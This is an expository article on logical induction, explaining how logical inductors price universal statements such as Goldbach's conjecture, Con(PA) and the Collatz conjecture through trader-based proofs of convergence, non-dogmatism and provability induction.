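# How Logical Inductors Assign Probabilities to Universal Statements

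## What is a logical inductor, and how does it read a universal statement?

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal mathematical language and revises those probabilities as a separate procedure proves theorems. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined logical inductors and proved that they exist. The paper is about logical uncertainty, which is a reasoner's uncertainty about a mathematical claim it has not yet had the time or means to settle.

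Many famous open problems in mathematics are universal statements, sentences of the form "for every x, ψ(x)". An example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A single counterexample would disprove it, but checking cases one at a time can never prove it, because there are infinitely many. How a logical inductor assigns a probability to such a sentence depends on how its definition handles the word "every".

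### Why ordinary probability theory does not cover arithmetic

Someone can know exactly which program a computer is running and still not know what it will output. If an unseen coin toss set the input, the uncertainty is about the world, and looking at the coin removes it. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and nobody has worked that out, there is nothing to observe and only more thinking helps. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of observations, works well for the coin, but Garrabrant and colleagues argue that probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about the digit.

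The trouble comes from the basic law of probability that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose φ is true. Then "1+1=2" implies φ, since a true sentence follows from anything. Anyone who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ must get probability 0. Either way, obeying the law requires being certain of the right answer before doing the calculation. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

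Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, describes the same difficulty in terms of models. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's axioms hold. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability and gives every theorem probability 1. The coherent assignments are exactly those that come from distributing probability over the models. A theorem holds in every model, so a coherent assignment gives it probability 1 from the start, however long its shortest proof is. From here on, the background theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, and PA is assumed to prove only truths.

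One could suspend the law until someone has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking proposed a relaxation of this kind in 1967. But this doesn't answer the original question of what the probabilities should be before the proof is found.

Logical induction starts from betting. In the traditional defence of the laws of probability, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is far too strict for mathematics, because a bookie who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can construct such a set. Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the standard in two ways. The bookies must be able to compute their bets quickly, and the reasoner fails only if one of them can win without limit while risking a limited amount.

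### Prices, proofs and worlds

The definition treats probabilities as prices. A share in the sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, and P_n(φ) is its price on day n. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day, and each list gives a price for every sentence.

Writing the prices down separates what a reasoner has worked out from what it could work out. Most people know at a glance that "1+1 is even" is true. If the sum were a long row of ones, they could still work out whether it was even just by counting, but they wouldn't know until they had counted.

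The market receives theorems from a deductive process, a computable procedure that releases more of them each day. Formally, the process is a sequence of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3, ..., each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems of PA that have a proof of at most n characters.

The definition also needs a way to value a share in a sentence that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and it uses worlds for this. A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives, so "A and B" is true exactly when both A and B are. A world is plausible on day n if it also labels every sentence in D_n true. This is a weak requirement, since some plausible worlds label "1+1=2" false until the deductive process has released enough sentences to settle it. As theorems accumulate, they rule out more worlds,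 and the worlds that remain plausible every day are the ones consistent with PA as a whole.

Logical induction values shares by what they are worth in each plausible world, so a share can have value even if its sentence is never proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only on proof, the result would be a market in provability, and a sentence with no proof would be worth nothing even if it were true. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two sentences φ and ψ, neither of them provable, for which PA does prove "φ or ψ". Someone who buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents spends $5. Once the disjunction appears in the deductive process, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. The market counts this as a profit of at least $5, although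 neither sentence will ever be proved.

### Traders and the logical induction criterion

A trader is a strategy that produces an order to buy and sell shares each day. Suppose a share of "1+1=2" costs 90 cents, "1+1≠2" 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture 98 cents. A trader might buy four shares of the first, sell three of the second and sell one of the third, spending a net $2.47. The last sale is a bet that 98 cents is too high a price. It loses 2 cents if the conjecture is true and gains 98 cents if it is false.

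Traders must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to write down the order for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Their orders may depend on prices, including those of the same day, but only continuously, without sudden jumps. Without this second restriction, a trader could exploit a sentence such as "this sentence is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents" by buying at any price below 50 cents and selling at any other price, and it would win whatever the price was. A continuous strategy must pass from buying to selling through some price at which it does neither, so it can't win at every price.

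After n days, a trader holds shares and has some cash or debt. This position has a value in each world that is plausible on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues call these values, taken over all days, the plausible assessments of the trader's net worth. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values is bounded below but not above.

Their example is a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day and a trader who buys one share of it every day. Suppose the theorem enters the deductive process on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has paid $4.50, and its nine shares are worth nothing in the least favourable plausible world, so its net worth there is −$4.50. From day 10 onwards each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is 50 cents ahead for every day it has traded, or $500 ahead on day 1,000. The trader exploits the market because its net worth never falls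 below −$4.50 and its gains grow without limit.

If instead PA can neither prove nor refute the sentence, a trader who makes the same daily purchase at 50 cents gains more and more in the worlds where the sentence is true. But PA never rules out the worlds where it is false, and in those the trader's losses grow without limit. Its net worth is not bounded below, so it does not exploit the market, and this trader does not force the price to change.

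A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. A logical inductor is any market that satisfies the criterion. Yuan describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition, but notes that it is stronger than it looks, because a trader can profit from any pattern it can compute efficiently for as long as the prices don't reflect it. For example, if no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" must settle near 10 cents for large n, since traders could profit from any persistent error in either direction.

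Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one. Their algorithm runs through a list of all efficiently computable traders and scales down each one's orders so that it cannot lose more than a fixed budget in any plausible world. It then combines them into a single trader, giving smaller and smaller weights to traders further down the list so that the total risk stays finite. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so it is enough to prevent the combined trader from doing so. The day's prices are based on a rule that raises the price of whatever the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a set of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At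 those prices the trader buys only what already costs $1 and sells only what already costs nothing, so it cannot gain in any world. The algorithm searches through rational numbers until it finds prices close enough to that point to limit the trader's gain on day n to at most 2^(−n) dollars. The gains over all days add up to no more than $1, so the combined trader fails to exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result impractical, as the search is far too slow to use.

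### How the framework treats "every"

The only logic built into the worlds is the logic of connectives. Garrabrant and colleagues break each sentence into its smallest parts joined by "and", "or", "not" and the like, and treat those parts as atoms, which a world may freely label true or false. "1+1=2" is an atom, and so is any sentence that begins "there is an x such that", however complex the rest of it is. "For every x, ψ(x)" is shorthand for "it is not the case that there is an x for which ψ(x) fails".

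Goldbach's conjecture is therefore the negation of one atom, "some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes". The instances of a quantified sentence are the sentences ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, each of which applies ψ to one number. The logic of connectives does not link a quantified sentence to its instances, so without further constraints a world could label the conjecture true and "28 is the sum of two primes" false.

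The deductive process links a universal statement to its instances. The axioms of first-order logic include the principle of specialization, which supplies the sentence "if ψ(x) holds for every x, then ψ(n) holds" for each number n. The framework does not provide these axioms, so for a theory such as PA, the deductive process has to release them over time, like any other theorem.

Suppose the process has released the specialization axiom for the number 5 and a proof that ψ(5) is false. Every plausible world must then make the axiom true and ψ(5) false. If "for every x, ψ(x)" were true in such a world, the axiom would make ψ(5) true too, so every plausible world must make the universal statement false. If its market price is still positive, a trader can sell shares at that price without risk.

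Proved instances do not force the universal statement to be true. Suppose the process has released every instance from ψ(0) to ψ(1,000,000), with all the corresponding axioms. Each axiom has the form "if the universal statement holds, then this instance holds", which is true whenever the instance is true. A world can therefore satisfy all these sentences and still label the universal statement false. This holds even for all the instances together. The price may well rise as instances come in, but no trader can treat them as a guarantee that a share in the universal statement will be worth $1.

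A proof of the universal statement does force it to be true. In PA, such proofs usually rest on mathematical induction, which says that if ψ(0) holds, and if ψ(x) implies ψ(x+1) for every x, then ψ holds for every number. The second premise is itself a universal statement, so a list of instances does not establish it. Other approaches to probability in logic build in a stronger link between instances and universal statements from the start. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that fixing in advance which objects the quantifiers range over commits one to the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of a universal statement to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances are all true.

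### Goldbach's conjecture and the twin prime conjecture

A finite computation can check each instance of Goldbach's conjecture. For 28, one tries pairs of primes and soon finds 5 and 23; for a counterexample, one would try every possible pair and find that none worked. Logicians call a universal statement whose instances can be checked this way a Π1 statement. If a Π1 statement is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA is strong enough to carry out the finite calculation that shows this. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 statement.

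The twin prime conjecture has a second quantifier inside the first: for every x there is a y larger than x such that y and y+2 are both prime. It is a Π2 statement, one of the form "for every x there is a y such that θ(x,y)", where a finite computation can check θ for any given pair of numbers. Its true instances are still easy to confirm. For x = 100, a search immediately finds 101 and 103. But if there were no twin primes beyond some number, a search starting from that number would run forever without ever showing that there was nothing to find. Refuting the conjecture would require proving that no twin primes exist beyond some number, which is itself a universal claim, and PA might have no proof of it.

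A sentence is provable if PA proves it, refutable if PA proves its negation, and independent if PA does neither. Gödel showed in 1931 that independent sentences exist. A standard example is the consistency of PA itself, which Garrabrant and colleagues write as the universal statement that, for every n, no proof of a contradiction from PA has n or fewer symbols. This is a Π1 statement, since for each n there are only finitely many candidate proofs to check. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove it. Assuming PA proves only truths, PA cannot refute it either.

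It follows that every independent Π1 statement is true, because a false one would be refutable. This is little help to an algorithm, since no algorithm can list exactly the independent sentences. The inference also fails for Π2 statements. For example, "For every x there is a y that encodes a proof of a contradiction from PA" is a Π2 statement, although the condition on y does not depend on x. It is false, but PA cannot refute it without proving its own consistency.

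### Numbers beyond the ordinary numbers

PA can prove every instance of a universal statement without proving the statement itself, because its axioms do not rule out objects other than the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

A nonstandard model of PA contains the ordinary numbers and also extra numbers, each larger than every ordinary number. If c is an extra number, the model also contains c+1 and c−1, because the axioms give every number a successor and every number except 0 a predecessor. Subtracting 1 from c repeatedly never reaches an ordinary number, so the extra numbers form chains that are endless in both directions. There are many such chains, since 2c lies on a higher one than c, and half of c, rounded down if necessary, lies on a lower one. Arithmetic on all these numbers, ordinary and extra, obeys every axiom of PA.

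Structures like this exist because proofs are finite. We can add to PA a new name c and the infinitely many axioms "c is greater than 0", "c is greater than 1", "c is greater than 2" and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these axioms, and for any finite selection, some large enough ordinary number satisfies them all. So the extended theory is consistent, and by another theorem of Gödel's, every consistent first-order theory has a model. In a model of the extended theory, c stands for something larger than every ordinary number.

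Suppose a Π1 statement is independent of PA, as the consistency of PA is. Since PA does not prove the statement, adding its negation to PA gives a consistent theory, and this theory has a model that contains a counterexample. The counterexample must be one of the model's extra elements, because every ordinary instance of the statement is true and PA proves it. When the statement is the consistency of PA, the counterexample satisfies the formula for being the length of a proof of a contradiction, although no ordinary number is the length of such a proof.

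Garrabrant and colleagues observe that the deductive process never reveals evidence against nonstandard numbers, so a logical inductor over PA "remains open to the possibility". Its prices converge to a coherent assignment, which, by the result Yuan describes, amounts to a probability distribution over the models of PA. The limiting price of a universal statement is therefore the total probability of the models in which it has no counterexample, standard or nonstandard. For any sentence independent of PA, the limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1.

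## What happens to the price of a universal statement in the long run?

A price has a limit only if it eventually settles toward a single value. The definition of a logical inductor does not directly require this, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its prices always converge, so none can swing between 30 and 70 cents forever. They use the same kind of argument for their other results about limits. They suppose that the prices lack the property they want to prove, and construct an efficiently computable trader that would exploit the market as a result. No such trader can exploit a logical inductor, so its prices must have the property.

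### Why every price converges

Suppose the price of a sentence φ never settles. Prices stay between 0 and 1, so a price with no limit must keep returning close to at least two different values, crossing some fixed gap between them infinitely often. For example, suppose it infinitely often falls below 40 cents and then rises above 60 cents. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 40 cents, sell it when the price is above 60 cents, and repeat. Each round earns at least 20 cents, so the trader's profit grows without limit while it never has more than 40 cents at risk, which means it exploits the market.

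The trader reacts to prices as they appear, so it doesn't have to predict the swings. Its thresholds of 40 and 60 cents are constants written into its strategy. There is one such trader for every pair of rational thresholds, and none of them can exploit a logical inductor, so nobody needs to know in advance which pair a given price would keep crossing.

The trader's profit also doesn't depend on whether φ is true, because in each round it buys a share at a low price and sells it at a higher one. The convergence theorem therefore covers every sentence, including those that PA neither proves nor disproves.

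Probability theorists use the same strategy to prove Doob's upcrossing inequality, which limits how often certain random sequences can cross a gap. *50.1.Upcrossings Before*, a set of lecture notes on the inequality, points out that if the price falls after the purchase, the next upward crossing cancels the loss.

This sketch is not yet a proof, because traders must respond continuously to prices, and this one jumps from doing nothing to buying a whole share as the price falls past 40 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the jump with a gradual change. With the same numbers, their trader starts to buy when the price drops below 45 cents and buys more the lower the price is. At 42.5 cents it buys half of what it still needs to own one share, and at 40 cents or less it buys all of what it needs. It starts to sell when the price rises above 55 cents and sells everything it holds at 60 cents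 or more.

The trader must also limit its risk. If it bought another share every day the price was low, it might buy 10 shares before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third. It would profit from each batch, but its potential loss while waiting for the next rise would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the full proof keeps track of its holdings and never owns more than one share.

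The trader pays at most 45 cents a share and receives at least 55 cents. If V is the total number of shares it has bought and sold so far, counting fractions, its cash is at least −0.50 + 0.05V dollars. Each complete swing of the price adds two to V, because the trader buys one share and sells one. If the swings never stop, V grows without limit, and so does the cash. Any share the trader still holds is worth at least zero in every world, so the trader's net worth also grows without limit in every world.

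### Why theorems go to 1 and refutable sentences to 0

Convergence alone does not determine the limiting prices. To be coherent, they must meet three conditions, which the logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 to be sufficient. Every theorem must have limiting price 1, every refutable sentence must have limiting price 0, and if PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" must be the sum of their limiting prices.

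Suppose the price of a universal statement that PA proves, such as "x² + x is even for every x", converged to 90 cents. From some day onwards, the price would stay below 95 cents and the deductive process would contain the theorem. A trader can wait until that day and then buy one share every day. Each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader makes at least 5 cents a day without risk. The starting day is another constant written into its strategy. The same argument rules out every limit below $1. If PA refutes the statement, a trader who sells shares in it rules out every limit above $0.

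For the third condition, suppose φ and ψ cannot both be true and their prices have settled at 30 and 40 cents, while "φ or ψ" costs only 60 cents. A trader can buy a share of the disjunction for 60 cents and sell one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents. If either sentence is true, the $1 the trader receives on the disjunction covers the $1 owed on that sentence. If neither is true, all three shares are worthless. The trader keeps 10 cents in every plausible world and can repeat the trade every day. If the disjunction is too expensive, the trader can profit from the reverse trade.

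The third condition implies that the limiting prices of a sentence and its negation add up to $1, since "φ or not φ" is a theorem. The limiting price of a universal statement is therefore $1 minus the limiting price of "there is a counterexample".

Coherence also relates universal statements to each other, even when PA settles neither of them. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, because subtracting 3 from such a number leaves an even number above 2. So the limiting price of the statement about odd numbers can't be lower than that of Goldbach's conjecture. A universal statement also can't have a higher limiting price than any of its instances, and two statements that PA proves equivalent have the same limiting price. These rules hold exactly only in the limit, so prices on a given day may break them.

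A simple method can make the probabilities of exactly the theorems go to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns probability 0 to every sentence, searches through all proofs, and changes a sentence's probability to 1 when it finds a proof. This reasoner does not have coherent limits, because it gives probability 0 to both an independent sentence and its negation. Coherence requires the two probabilities to add up to 1 but allows any split, including 1 for the independent sentence and 0 for its negation.

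### Why an unsettled statement does not go to 0 or 1

According to the non-dogmatism theorem, a logical inductor's price for a sentence converges to 0 only if PA refutes the sentence, and to 1 only if PA proves it.

Suppose PA does not refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0. A trader can buy one share when the price first falls below 50 cents, another when it first falls below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, halving the threshold each time. If the price drops from 60 cents to 10 cents in a day, the trader buys three shares at 10 cents each. Each share costs less than its threshold, and the thresholds add up to $1, so the trader always spends less than $1 in total.

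If the price tends to 0, it eventually falls below every threshold, so the trader keeps buying. After 1,000 purchases, the trader has 1,000 shares and has spent less than $1. Because PA does not refute φ, on every day φ is true in some plausible world. In that world the shares are worth $1,000, so the trader is more than $999 ahead. In the worlds where φ is false, it has lost less than $1. Its net worth is bounded below but not above, so it exploits the market.

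The argument fails for a refutable sentence, whose price should tend to 0. If the trader has bought seven shares by the day the deductive process refutes φ, those shares and any later ones are worthless in every plausible world from then on. The trader's net worth was never above $7 in any plausible world, and it cannot rise again. The argument also fails if the price tends to a positive value. If the price fell steadily towards 3 cents, the trader would buy shares at the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 and then stop. The argument therefore rules out a limit of 0 but doesn't show how far above 0 the limit must be. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on the complexity of the sentence.

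Suppose PA does not prove φ but the price of φ tends to 1. This time the trader sells one share when the price first rises above 1/2, another at 3/4, another at 7/8, and so on. For each share, it receives the price at once and owes $1 if φ is true. If φ is true, the trader loses less than 50 cents on the first sale, less than 25 cents on the second and less than 12.5 cents on the third, so its total loss is again less than $1. If φ is false, it owes nothing and keeps all the money, which exceeds $9 after ten sales and grows without limit.

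When φ is a universal statement, this trader is betting that it has a counterexample. PA does not prove φ, so on every day φ is false in some plausible worlds, even if it holds for every ordinary number. The definition of exploitation counts the trader's gains in those worlds. The result therefore depends on the decision to value shares in every plausible world, including worlds where some truths about the ordinary numbers are false.

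The full proof again makes the trading continuous. Garrabrant and colleagues divide the purchases into numbered lots of at most one share each. The trader starts buying the first lot when the price drops below 1/2 and completes it once the price is at or below 1/4. It buys the second lot as the price falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and so on. On a day when the price is halfway through the range for a lot, the trader buys half of what remains of that lot. It still pays at most 50 cents for the first lot, 25 cents for the second, and so on, so the total stays within $1. If the price tends to 0, it completes every lot. The trader is efficiently computable because its orders for the first n days can be written down in time polynomial in n.

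Appendix G of the 2016 paper proves the same theorem another way, using a sequence of traders in which each risks at most $1 and the kth can gain at least k dollars in some plausible world. Each trader's gains may be limited, so none of them needs to exploit the market alone, but a trader that combines them can. It gives a weight of 1/2 to one trader, 1/4 to another, 1/8 to another and so on, and it picks traders whose possible gains grow faster than the weights shrink. For example, the trader with weight 1/1,024 might be one that can gain at least $10,240, which would add at least $10 to the total. The combined trader risks at most $1 and has no limit on its gains. Garrabrant and colleagues use this construction to prove the lower bound that depends on complexity, and non-dogmatism follows as a special case.

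Non-dogmatism resembles what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, which forbids probabilities of 0 and 1 for anything that logic does not settle, because Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from either value. A logical inductor can break this rule on some days. If we set its price for every sentence to 0 on day 23 and left all other days unchanged, it would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days gives no trader an unlimited profit. But the non-dogmatism theorem does prevent the price of a sentence from converging to 0 without a refutation or to 1 without a proof.

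### The three outcomes for a Π1 statement

These results leave three possibilities for a Π1 statement: it is false and PA refutes it, it is true and PA proves it, or it is true and PA cannot prove it.

| Π1 statement | Status in PA | Limiting price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Refutable | 0 | Every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime |
| True, with a proof | Provable | 1 | x² + x is even for every x |
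| True, without a proof | Independent | Strictly between 0 and 1 | PA is consistent |

Pierre de Fermat's conjecture that 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime for every natural number n is an example of a false universal statement. It holds for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, where the values are 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. It fails for n = 5, because 4,294,967,297 is 641 times 6,700,417. The conjecture's price could be high on early days, when the deductive process has released only the first few instances. But the factorisation refutes the conjecture, so its price must tend to 0.

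The table implies that a Π1 statement is true exactly when its limiting price is above 0, so anyone who knew all the limiting prices would know which Π1 statements were true. But the market gives only each day's price. A price of 2 cents on day 1,000,000 might later fall toward 0, stay at 2 cents, or rise to $1, and no computable rule determines how long one must wait to find out.

Goldbach's conjecture belongs in one of the three rows, but nobody knows which. Suppose someone showed, by an argument that goes beyond PA, that PA can neither prove nor refute it. The conjecture would then be true, like every independent Π1 statement. But a logical inductor over PA would still assign it a limiting price below 1, because the deductive process only releases what PA proves.

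### The consistency of PA

For example, the statement that PA is consistent, written Con(PA), is true, but PA cannot prove it. The market receives only what PA proves.

If the price of Con(PA) tended to 0, a trader could exploit the market by buying at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, because PA never refutes Con(PA) and so it is always true in some plausible world. If the price tended to 1, a trader could exploit the market by selling at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, because PA cannot prove Con(PA) and so worlds where PA is inconsistent always remain plausible. The price must therefore converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

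Garrabrant and colleagues stress that the limiting price of PA's consistency is not guaranteed to be high, even though, for any computable bound, a logical inductor learns to trust that PA has no proof of a contradiction shorter than that bound. The limiting price is a misleading measure of how well supported PA's consistency is, because models with a nonstandard counterexample also lower it.

Coherence constrains how the prices of such statements compare. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the usual foundation for mathematics, is much stronger than PA and can prove Con(PA). PA can prove that if ZFC is consistent, then so is PA, because any contradiction in PA would carry over to ZFC, so the limiting price of "ZFC is consistent" is at most that of Con(PA). If ZFC is inconsistent, a finite proof shows it, and the limiting price of "ZFC is consistent" is 0. If ZFC is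 consistent, PA cannot prove that it is, and the limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1.

A price strictly between 0 and 1 also lets a logical inductor reason about both the case where the sentence is true and the case where it is false. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B, so it is undefined if B has probability 0. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presents non-dogmatism as useful because it makes it easy to condition on sentences that are neither proved nor disproved and still get a coherent result. In the limit, another sentence has a probability given that PA is consistent and a probability given that PA is inconsistent. If the limiting price of Con(PA) were 1, the second probability would be undefined.

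### Π2 statements and the Collatz conjecture

A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that θ(x,y)". A false Π2 statement may be independent of PA, because no search can confirm that some x has no matching y.

A limiting price of 0 means that PA refutes the statement, and a limiting price of 1 means that PA proves it. A limit strictly between 0 and 1 means that PA does neither. In that case a Π1 statement must be true, but a Π2 statement may be true or false.

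One false Π2 statement with a positive limiting price is "for every x there is a y that encodes a proof of a contradiction from PA". PA proves that this is equivalent to the negation of Con(PA), so the two limiting prices add up to $1. If the price of Con(PA) converges to 60 cents, the price of the false statement converges to 40 cents. The limiting price of Con(PA) is not guaranteed to be above 50 cents, so the false statement could have the higher limiting price.

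True Π2 statements can also be independent of PA. According to Goodstein's theorem, every sequence of numbers that follows a certain fixed rule eventually comes down to 0, though it usually grows enormous first. Reuben Goodstein proved this in 1944 with methods that go beyond PA, and Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove it. The theorem's limiting price over PA is strictly between 0 and 1, like that of a false Π2 statement that PA fails to refute.

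The Collatz conjecture concerns a similar kind of sequence, but nobody knows whether it is true. The sequence can start from any positive whole number. Each even number n is followed by n/2, and each odd number n by 3n + 1. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. The conjecture is that for every starting number x there is a number of steps y after which the sequence from x is at 1, so it is a Π2 statement.

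The conjecture could fail in two ways, one of which is that a second cycle exists. After reaching 1, the sequence repeats 1, 4, 2, 1 for ever, and another set of numbers might also lead back to itself without including 1. A finite calculation could check such a cycle by applying the rule to each number in turn. PA could then prove by mathematical induction that a sequence starting in the cycle never leaves it and so never reaches 1. PA would thus refute the conjecture, and the conjecture's price would converge to 0.

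The other possibility is a starting number whose sequence never repeats. Such a sequence would take infinitely many different values, so it would eventually exceed any bound, although it might fall many times along the way. PA might prove from some pattern in the growth that the sequence never reaches 1, and the price would then converge to 0 here too. But no finite stretch of the sequence would be enough to prove this, because a sequence that hasn't reached 1 after a million steps could still reach it later, as the sequence from 27 does after its climb. If PA had no proof that the conjecture fails, the limiting price would still be positive even though the conjecture would be false.

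Splitting the conjecture into two statements separates the two possibilities. The first statement, that there is no cycle other than 1, 4, 2, is Π1, because a finite calculation can check whether a given starting number recurs within a given number of steps. The second, that every sequence eventually repeats a value, is Π2. PA proves that the two together are equivalent to the Collatz conjecture, so by coherence the conjecture's limiting price is no higher than that of either part. The first part has a limiting price of 0 if there is another cycle and a positive one if there is not. The second part can have a positive limiting price whether or not it is true.

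Nonstandard models explain why the false conjecture could keep a positive price. If PA did not refute the conjecture, it would hold in some model of PA. In that model, even a sequence that in fact grows for ever from an ordinary starting number would have to reach 1 after some number of steps. That number would have to be one of the model's extra, nonstandard numbers, because PA can calculate where the sequence is after any ordinary number of steps. Nonstandard numbers can therefore keep the price of a true Π1 statement below 1 by serving as counterexamples, and keep the price of a false Π2 statement above 0 by supplying the missing y.

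## Why does a search that finds no counterexample not lead to certainty?

Suppose that a Π1 statement φ, "for every x, ψ(x)", is true but PA cannot prove it, and that its price stays at 50 cents. A computer checks one instance a day, starting with ψ(0), and every instance holds. A trader buys one share of φ each day. Because φ is true, the trader seems to be paying 50 cents for shares worth a dollar, yet the trader never exploits the market.

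### A bet that never pays out

The trader's possible losses grow as fast as its possible gains, as they do for any independent sentence bought at a steady 50 cents. After a million days, the trader is $500,000 ahead in the plausible worlds where φ is true and $500,000 behind in those where φ is false.

The search does not help the trader because it does not eliminate every world where φ is false. It eliminates only those where an instance that the computer has checked is false. Since PA does not prove φ, φ is false in some world where every instance is true. That world remains plausible however far the search goes, and in it the trader loses another 50 cents every day.

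Changing the size of the bets doesn't help the trader. If it has bought S shares at p dollars each, it is (1 − p)S dollars ahead in worlds where φ is true and pS dollars behind in worlds where φ is false. When the price stays at 50 cents, these two amounts are equal, so the trader can't have unlimited gains with limited losses. A buyer can achieve that only if the price falls towards 0, as in the proof of non-dogmatism.

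The trader might also try to offset its risk by trading in the instances. Buying ψ(7) and selling φ is safe, because φ implies ψ(7), but that trade only keeps the price of φ from settling above the price of ψ(7). To push the price of φ up, the trader would have to buy φ and sell ψ(7). That trade loses $1 in any world where ψ(7) is true and φ is false. Selling "the first million instances all hold" instead of ψ(7) carries the same risk, because all those instances are true and φ is false in some plausible world.

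### Provability induction

A bet on a single instance does pay out, because each instance is a theorem and the deductive process eventually releases it. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove a result they call provability induction. Let A_1, A_2, A_3, ... be an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, meaning that the time needed to write down A_n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Then

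P_n(A_n) → 1 as n → ∞.

If PA refutes every sentence in the sequence instead, P_n(A_n) tends to 0.

Coherence implies that each theorem's price converges to 1. Provability induction adds that, for large n, the price of the nth theorem is close to 1 by day n, even if the deductive process will not output that theorem until much later.

To prove it, suppose the price of A_n on day n is below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader waits for the first such day and buys one share of that day's sentence. It then buys nothing more until the deductive process has proved the sentence. At that point the share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least 10 cents, and it waits for the next day when the price is below 90 cents to repeat the process. It never has more than 90 cents at risk and it completes infinitely many rounds, so it exploits the market. The price of A_n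 on day n must therefore be at least 90 cents for all but finitely many n. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

The trader doesn't need advance information about when a proof will arrive. Each day it can rerun the beginning of the deductive process for a limited time, so it will detect the proof, though possibly late. In the full proof, the trader again responds gradually to prices.

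The trader in this proof can keep reusing the same dollar because every bet ends with a share that is certain to be worth $1. A share of an unprovable φ never becomes certain to be worth $1, so the 50 cents a trader spent on it on the first day remain at risk forever.

If A_1, A_2, A_3, ... is an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, then so is A_1, A_4, A_9, ..., so the price of A_{n²} on day n tends to 1 as n grows, just as the price of A_n does. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that these prices stay high, in the sense that the lowest price of A_n on day n or any later day tends to 1 as n grows. This is a special case of a theorem they call persistence of knowledge.

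"Logical Induction" compares a logical inductor to G. H. Hardy checking the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was famous for finding results without rigorous proofs. After Hardy has verified enough of the claims, he begins to trust new ones whose proofs are still far beyond him.

### A program that outputs only 0, 1 or 2

Garrabrant and colleagues apply provability induction to a program, prg, whose running time grows quickly with its input. The program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this.

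One such program takes a number n and examines every string of up to n symbols to see whether it is a proof of a contradiction from PA. If the program finds one, it outputs 3. Otherwise, it outputs the remainder when n is divided by 3. Since PA is consistent, the program never outputs 3. But a proof in PA that it never outputs 3 would amount to a proof in PA that PA is consistent, and no such proof exists.

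PA can still prove what the program does on any particular input. For the input 7, the proof records a run of the program, which examines all strings of up to 7 symbols, finds no contradiction and outputs 1. These proofs soon become enormous. With 100 possible symbols, there are 10^40 strings of exactly 20 symbols. But the sentence "prg(20) is 0, 1 or 2" is short, because it contains only the text of the program and the number 20.

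The sentences "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" for n = 1, 2, 3, ... are therefore an efficiently computable sequence of theorems, so the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1 as n grows. Suppose the deductive process doesn't release the nth sentence until day 2^n, which for n = 40 is more than a trillion days. Provability induction doesn't guarantee that the 40th sentence has a high price on day 40, but it does guarantee that from some n onwards, every sentence is priced above 99 cents on day n, even though the delay before its proof arrives keeps growing with n.

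The universal statement "for every x, prg(x) is 0, 1 or 2" is true, but PA can neither prove nor refute it, so its limiting price is strictly between $0 and $1. If that limit is 60 cents, then from some day on, the claim about each day's input is priced at nearly $1, while the claim about all inputs is priced at about 60 cents.

### Counterexamples beyond every computable bound

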